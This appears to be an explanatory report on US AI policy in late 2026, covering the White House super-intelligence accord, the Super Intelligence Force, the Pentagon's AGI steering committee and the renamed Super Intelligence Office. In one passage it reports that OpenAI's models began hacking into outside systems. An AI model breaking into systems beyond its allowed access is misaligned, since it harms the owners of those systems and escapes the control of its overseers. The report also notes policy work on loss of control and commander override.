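On 29 September 2026 Trump agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with five model developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that no court can enforce it. Amodei, who signed four days after Anthropic lost in the Washington court, described it as only a start.

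A few days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). It is a policy task force, not a military unit. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, so the official in charge of the intelligence agencies now also leads the White House's work on AI risk.

The force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle fast-moving AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force asked the president's science advisers to study three kinds of risk: cyberattacks on essential services, biological and other dual-use dangers, and loss of control over models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force also told AI companies to report incidents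 and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up its own organisation to write safety and security standards. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a similar body for American stockbrokers. That body can fine its members or expel them from the business. An AI version with the same powers would give the government much more influence than a one-page accord does, even if the companies funded and ran it.

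These events also test part of Aschenbrenner's forecast, that a frightening demonstration of AI's abilities would push Washington into starting a government project. Something like that demonstration had happened by September. Basu describes the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far, and mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking into outside systems. The government first responded by asking the companies to police themselves.

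His forecast could still come true, because it ran to 2028 and hacking incidents are less frightening than a home-made biological weapon. But alarm now seems less likely to lead to a government takeover than he suggested. Worried officials can choose lighter measures, and this administration has repeatedly said it does not want to slow American companies down.

### The committee that is supposed to study AGI

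Congress has ordered the Pentagon to plan for general AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the annual defence act that became law on 18 December 2025, required the department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee, and its other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. No earlier American body with AGI in its instructions appears to have had such senior members.

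The committee has to forecast which technologies might lead to AGI, write a policy for adopting and controlling it, and examine how commanders could override such a system. Its list of technologies includes the latest commercial models, AI agents, brain-like chips and ideas from cognitive science. DARPA funded work on the last two through its earlier SyNAPSE and BICA programmes. The committee must also assess whether America's adversaries are pursuing AGI and suggest defences against it.

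The section does not require the Pentagon to build AGI. The committee must estimate the money, staff and equipment the Pentagon would need for AI, so it could recommend a project to build AGI. But the text mostly refers to evaluating, adopting and governing these systems, which the Pentagon would also need to do if it bought them.

It is unclear whether the committee has ever met. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that, as of 30 June 2026, no public document showed that the Pentagon had set it up. No meeting seems to have been announced since then, but the law does not require announcements, so the committee may have been working without public notice. In March Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on the plans within 60 days.

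The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027. The committee has to meet only once every three months, so it might hold just three or four meetings before then. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will delegate the work to junior officials, whose report will avoid the difficult disagreements. They also note that the committee will continue until the end of 2027, so Congress could press it to implement its findings.

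Planning like this is compatible with all three positions, because a state would want such a committee whether it intended to build general AI, expected to buy it or feared facing it in war. The report could help distinguish between the positions. A request for a large computing cluster under military control would support the first. If the report advised commanders to avoid general systems in combat because nobody could test them well enough, that would support the second. Advice on contracts, testing and access to company models would support the third.

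### The Super Intelligence Office

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, the order that made "super intelligence" the government's term for AI. On 13 November, the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The office has a new logo and web address, but its existing programmes, requests for proposals and partnerships continue "uninterrupted", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

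Its best-known product is the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders follow a battle and direct their forces. Palantir built it, and the armed forces were using it widely before the change of name. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said its mission was now to use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to achieve military superiority in every domain. Under the September order, that term covers even a program that sorts photographs, so his statement is far less surprising than it would be under the older meaning.

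Vincent (2026) notes in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the order also has no effect on existing AI rules unless Congress changes the law. For example, Section 1535 still refers to "artificial general intelligence". Government documents will contain far more mentions of super intelligence after September 2026, but the increase will not be evidence of a change in research.

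The office's name may matter less than the redesign of its website, which now lists only two of the office's leaders. The Pentagon also would not tell Vincent who was running Maven. This secrecy is poor practice for an office that buys AI for the whole department, but it is not evidence of what kind of AI the office is developing.

### What classified work could hide

Public records can't rule out a secret American project to build general AI, because the intelligence agencies publish only their total budgets. For fiscal year 2026, they and the Pentagon's intelligence branches requested about $115 billion. A project that cost as much as Alphabet's capital spending in 2025 would take nearly four-fifths of that, and Congress's intelligence committees would surely notice it. A project costing $5 billion a year would take about 4 per cent and be much easier to conceal.

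Five billion dollars might pay for a serious attempt at one large model, but keeping up with the leading companies year after year would be harder. The project would need many scarce chips and specialists whose colleagues would notice their absence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission and guessed that the United States was working on a bomb. If well-known AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing, that would be a similar clue, although companies already publish less about their best models than they used to.

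The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is evidence that it has no secret model as good as the commercial ones. It was running classified work on Claude in 2026, spent months arguing about the terms and then moved the work to other companies' models. If it had an equally good model of its own, it could have used that instead. The evidence is not conclusive, because the few people who knew about a secret model might have kept it from the officials handling the contract.

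The government is much more likely to be secretly tuning commercial models than secretly building its own. The Pentagon has said that it uses military versions, but the public does not know what abilities they have gained or whether the companies have removed any safeguards. A company could also give an agency a copy of an unreleased model. Either arrangement would be cheap and leave few signs, since the expensive training would have happened in an ordinary commercial data centre. The government therefore probably directs some private AI in secret, and the public record likely understates this more than it understates government building.

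Congress's new checks may miss some of these systems. Another section of the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that systems still in research are also exempt, and that the most powerful ones may have very few users. The AGI committee's report must be public, but the Pentagon can put whatever it considers too sensitive in a classified annex.
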